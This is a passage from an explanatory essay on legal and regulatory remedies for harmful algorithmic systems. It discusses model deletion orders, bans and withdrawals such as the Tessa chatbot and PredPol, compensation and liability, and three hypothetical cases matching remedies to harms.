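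Deletion is a poor fit when the harm does not come from the data. A gun detector trained entirely on lawfully bought video could still mistake a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun and trigger a police response. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025, forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review) therefore distinguishes orders that target unlawful data from orders that target harmful use. The FTC's order against Rite Aid blurred this distinction. The agency objected to how stores had used a supplier's system, but it ordered Rite Aid to delete models derived from the stores' data, and those models might not include the one that made the errors.

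An order against harmful use resembles a product recall, which regulators can make more or less strict. A manufacturer may only have to add a warning or make a small repair, but in serious cases it must stop production and refund customers. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

Model deletion can also be out of proportion to the wrong. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) says it probably would be in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. In later work that Kaminski discusses in Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend describes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the whole model must be deleted if any of the data used to train it was unlawful. A company that trained a model on a billion documents would lose the whole model even if it had obtained only 1,000 of them, or one-millionth, unlawfully.

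Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, they could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, who would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski objects that courts would have to value the data, when avoiding such valuations was one of deletion's main attractions. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss milder options on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, including further training to change a model's behavior and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without rebuilding the model.

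Deleting a model can also harm other businesses that depend on it. If a clinic has built its appointment system on another company's model, deletion shuts down the clinic's system. The company that broke the law may be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose very little.

In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 settlements, orders and other remedies from several industries. They warn that it is technically hard to confirm that a company has fully destroyed its data or models, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff and skills to check. Deletion therefore works better with an audit. They also suggest considering whether researchers should analyse the data before it is deleted. Deletion could otherwise destroy the evidence of whom the model had harmed.

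### Bans and withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 well-documented systems and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place. Most of the organisations did so by choice. Few explained why, and those that did usually cited the harm. The researchers suspect that shareholders' concerns and financial forecasts also influenced these decisions.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. For example, Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, gave harmful advice, and one user posted an example on Instagram. An executive accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users protested, and the charity soon took Tessa down.

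Tessa was also easy to remove because little else depended on it. When American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to find a new process quickly, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to prepare and budget for a backup before they need one. A backup would also weaken the common argument that a faulty system should keep running during an audit because nothing can replace it.

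An owner who refuses to withdraw a system may face a ban. In the cases studied, obtaining a ban through the courts or a regulator often took several years, much longer than voluntary withdrawal. A new law that names the forbidden use is quicker, and legislators can pass it before anyone is hurt. Somerville, Massachusetts, for instance, banned city employees from using facial recognition. A temporary ban, such as the five-year one in the Rite Aid order, protects people while it lasts but does not fix the system, so someone needs to test it before use resumes.

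A system that one organisation abandons may stay in use elsewhere. Palo Alto dropped its contract with PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, but public records later showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other American cities. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software. The next buyer can at least learn about a system's problems from a published audit, but not from a quiet withdrawal.

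Withdrawing a system also seldom helps people already affected by its decisions. In most of the cases, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the owner had reconsidered past decisions. To their knowledge, employers did not revisit rejected applications, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare cases. An exception was the UK's algorithm for A-level grades, the school-leaving results universities use to select students. Exam boards replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments.

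### Compensation and liability

Compensation is rarer than withdrawal among these cases, and Xiao and colleagues also found it uncommon. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours. The state abandoned it after three years and paid a total of $460,000 to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others affected in much the same way received nothing. The supplier, interRAI, paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to change what it sold to others. Johnson and colleagues recommend making suppliers liable as well as the organisations that use their products.

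Large awards may not change a company's conduct. Chapman and colleagues report that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. They argue that damages alone are unlikely to make products safer when companies can pay them out of continuing profits. Earlier settlements required American tobacco companies to make payments, limit their advertising and publish internal documents. Researchers have since used those documents in hundreds of publications. Few auditors could have obtained them, because the companies handed them over only under pressure from lawsuits.

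Liability also has a drawback for audits. Plaintiffs use companies' internal research on harm as evidence against them, and Chapman and colleagues say some companies are cutting back on this research as a result. A court can counteract this by ordering a company to keep measuring the harm and report the figures.

Some harms, like the bias in DUO's checks, are visible only in group statistics. For these, *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points to lawsuits on behalf of a group, in which a court can also assign the remedy to the group. An audit's figures could serve as evidence in such a case.

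### Matching the remedy to the harm

Lee proposes that a remedy should respond to the harm that occurred and that courts should consider its effects on everyone in the supply chain. She adds that courts need a wide range of remedies because no single one meets both criteria in every case.

Chapman and colleagues agree that the choice depends on the harm, the product and the stage of the lawsuit. They recommend combining changes that prevent harm, tools that let users avoid or report it, and outside supervision. Auditors would work under an independent monitor and have no financial reason to certify compliance. The researchers do not generally recommend staff training or additional requests for users' consent, both common in past settlements, because they see little evidence that these work. The recommendations rest on past agreements and expert opinion, not a measured comparison of outcomes.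 One of the three organisations behind the recommendations, Tech Justice Law, also represents people suing chatbot companies.

These criteria lead to different answers in three hypothetical cases.

When the harm comes from a measurement error that can be fixed, an audit should come first. For example, a health service might use software to decide which patients need urgent appointments. If some clinics record weight in pounds but the software reads every figure as kilograms, some patients will get the wrong priority. The health service cannot correct the fault or find the affected patients until it knows which records are wrong. Staff can set priorities by hand in the meantime. Deletion would not address the harm, since the data were lawful, and a long ban could deprive patients of a useful tool. After the correction, the auditor should repeat the test, and the health service should contact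 patients whose treatment it delayed. Epic, a medical software company, took a similar course after independent investigators found flaws in its sepsis prediction program. It rebuilt the program with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

**A system whose purpose is unlawful.** A letting agency buys software designed to identify applicants of a particular religion so that it can reject them. The court should skip the audit and ban the system, because a more accurate version would discriminate more effectively. It should also stop the supplier from selling the software to other agencies, and can order deletion if the model has no lawful use. Before anything is deleted, the court needs to secure the agency's records so that rejected applicants can claim compensation. If the agency says the software only predicts unpaid rent, the software's purpose is in dispute,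 and an audit could help settle it.

Suppose a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm and the cause is disputed. The worker says the robot failed to stop, the manufacturer says the worker entered a forbidden area, and the employer had recently changed the robot's speed settings. A review of the cause should accompany other remedies. The employer should take the robot out of service and preserve its software and logs, because deleting or updating the software now would destroy evidence. The employer should also pay the worker's medical bills and lost wages without waiting for the result, and whoever is found responsible can reimburse the employer later. Recalling every robot of the same model would burden other warehouses because of one unexplained accident, so the manufacturer could start with a warning and a lower speed limit, and recall the robots if the review finds a defect.
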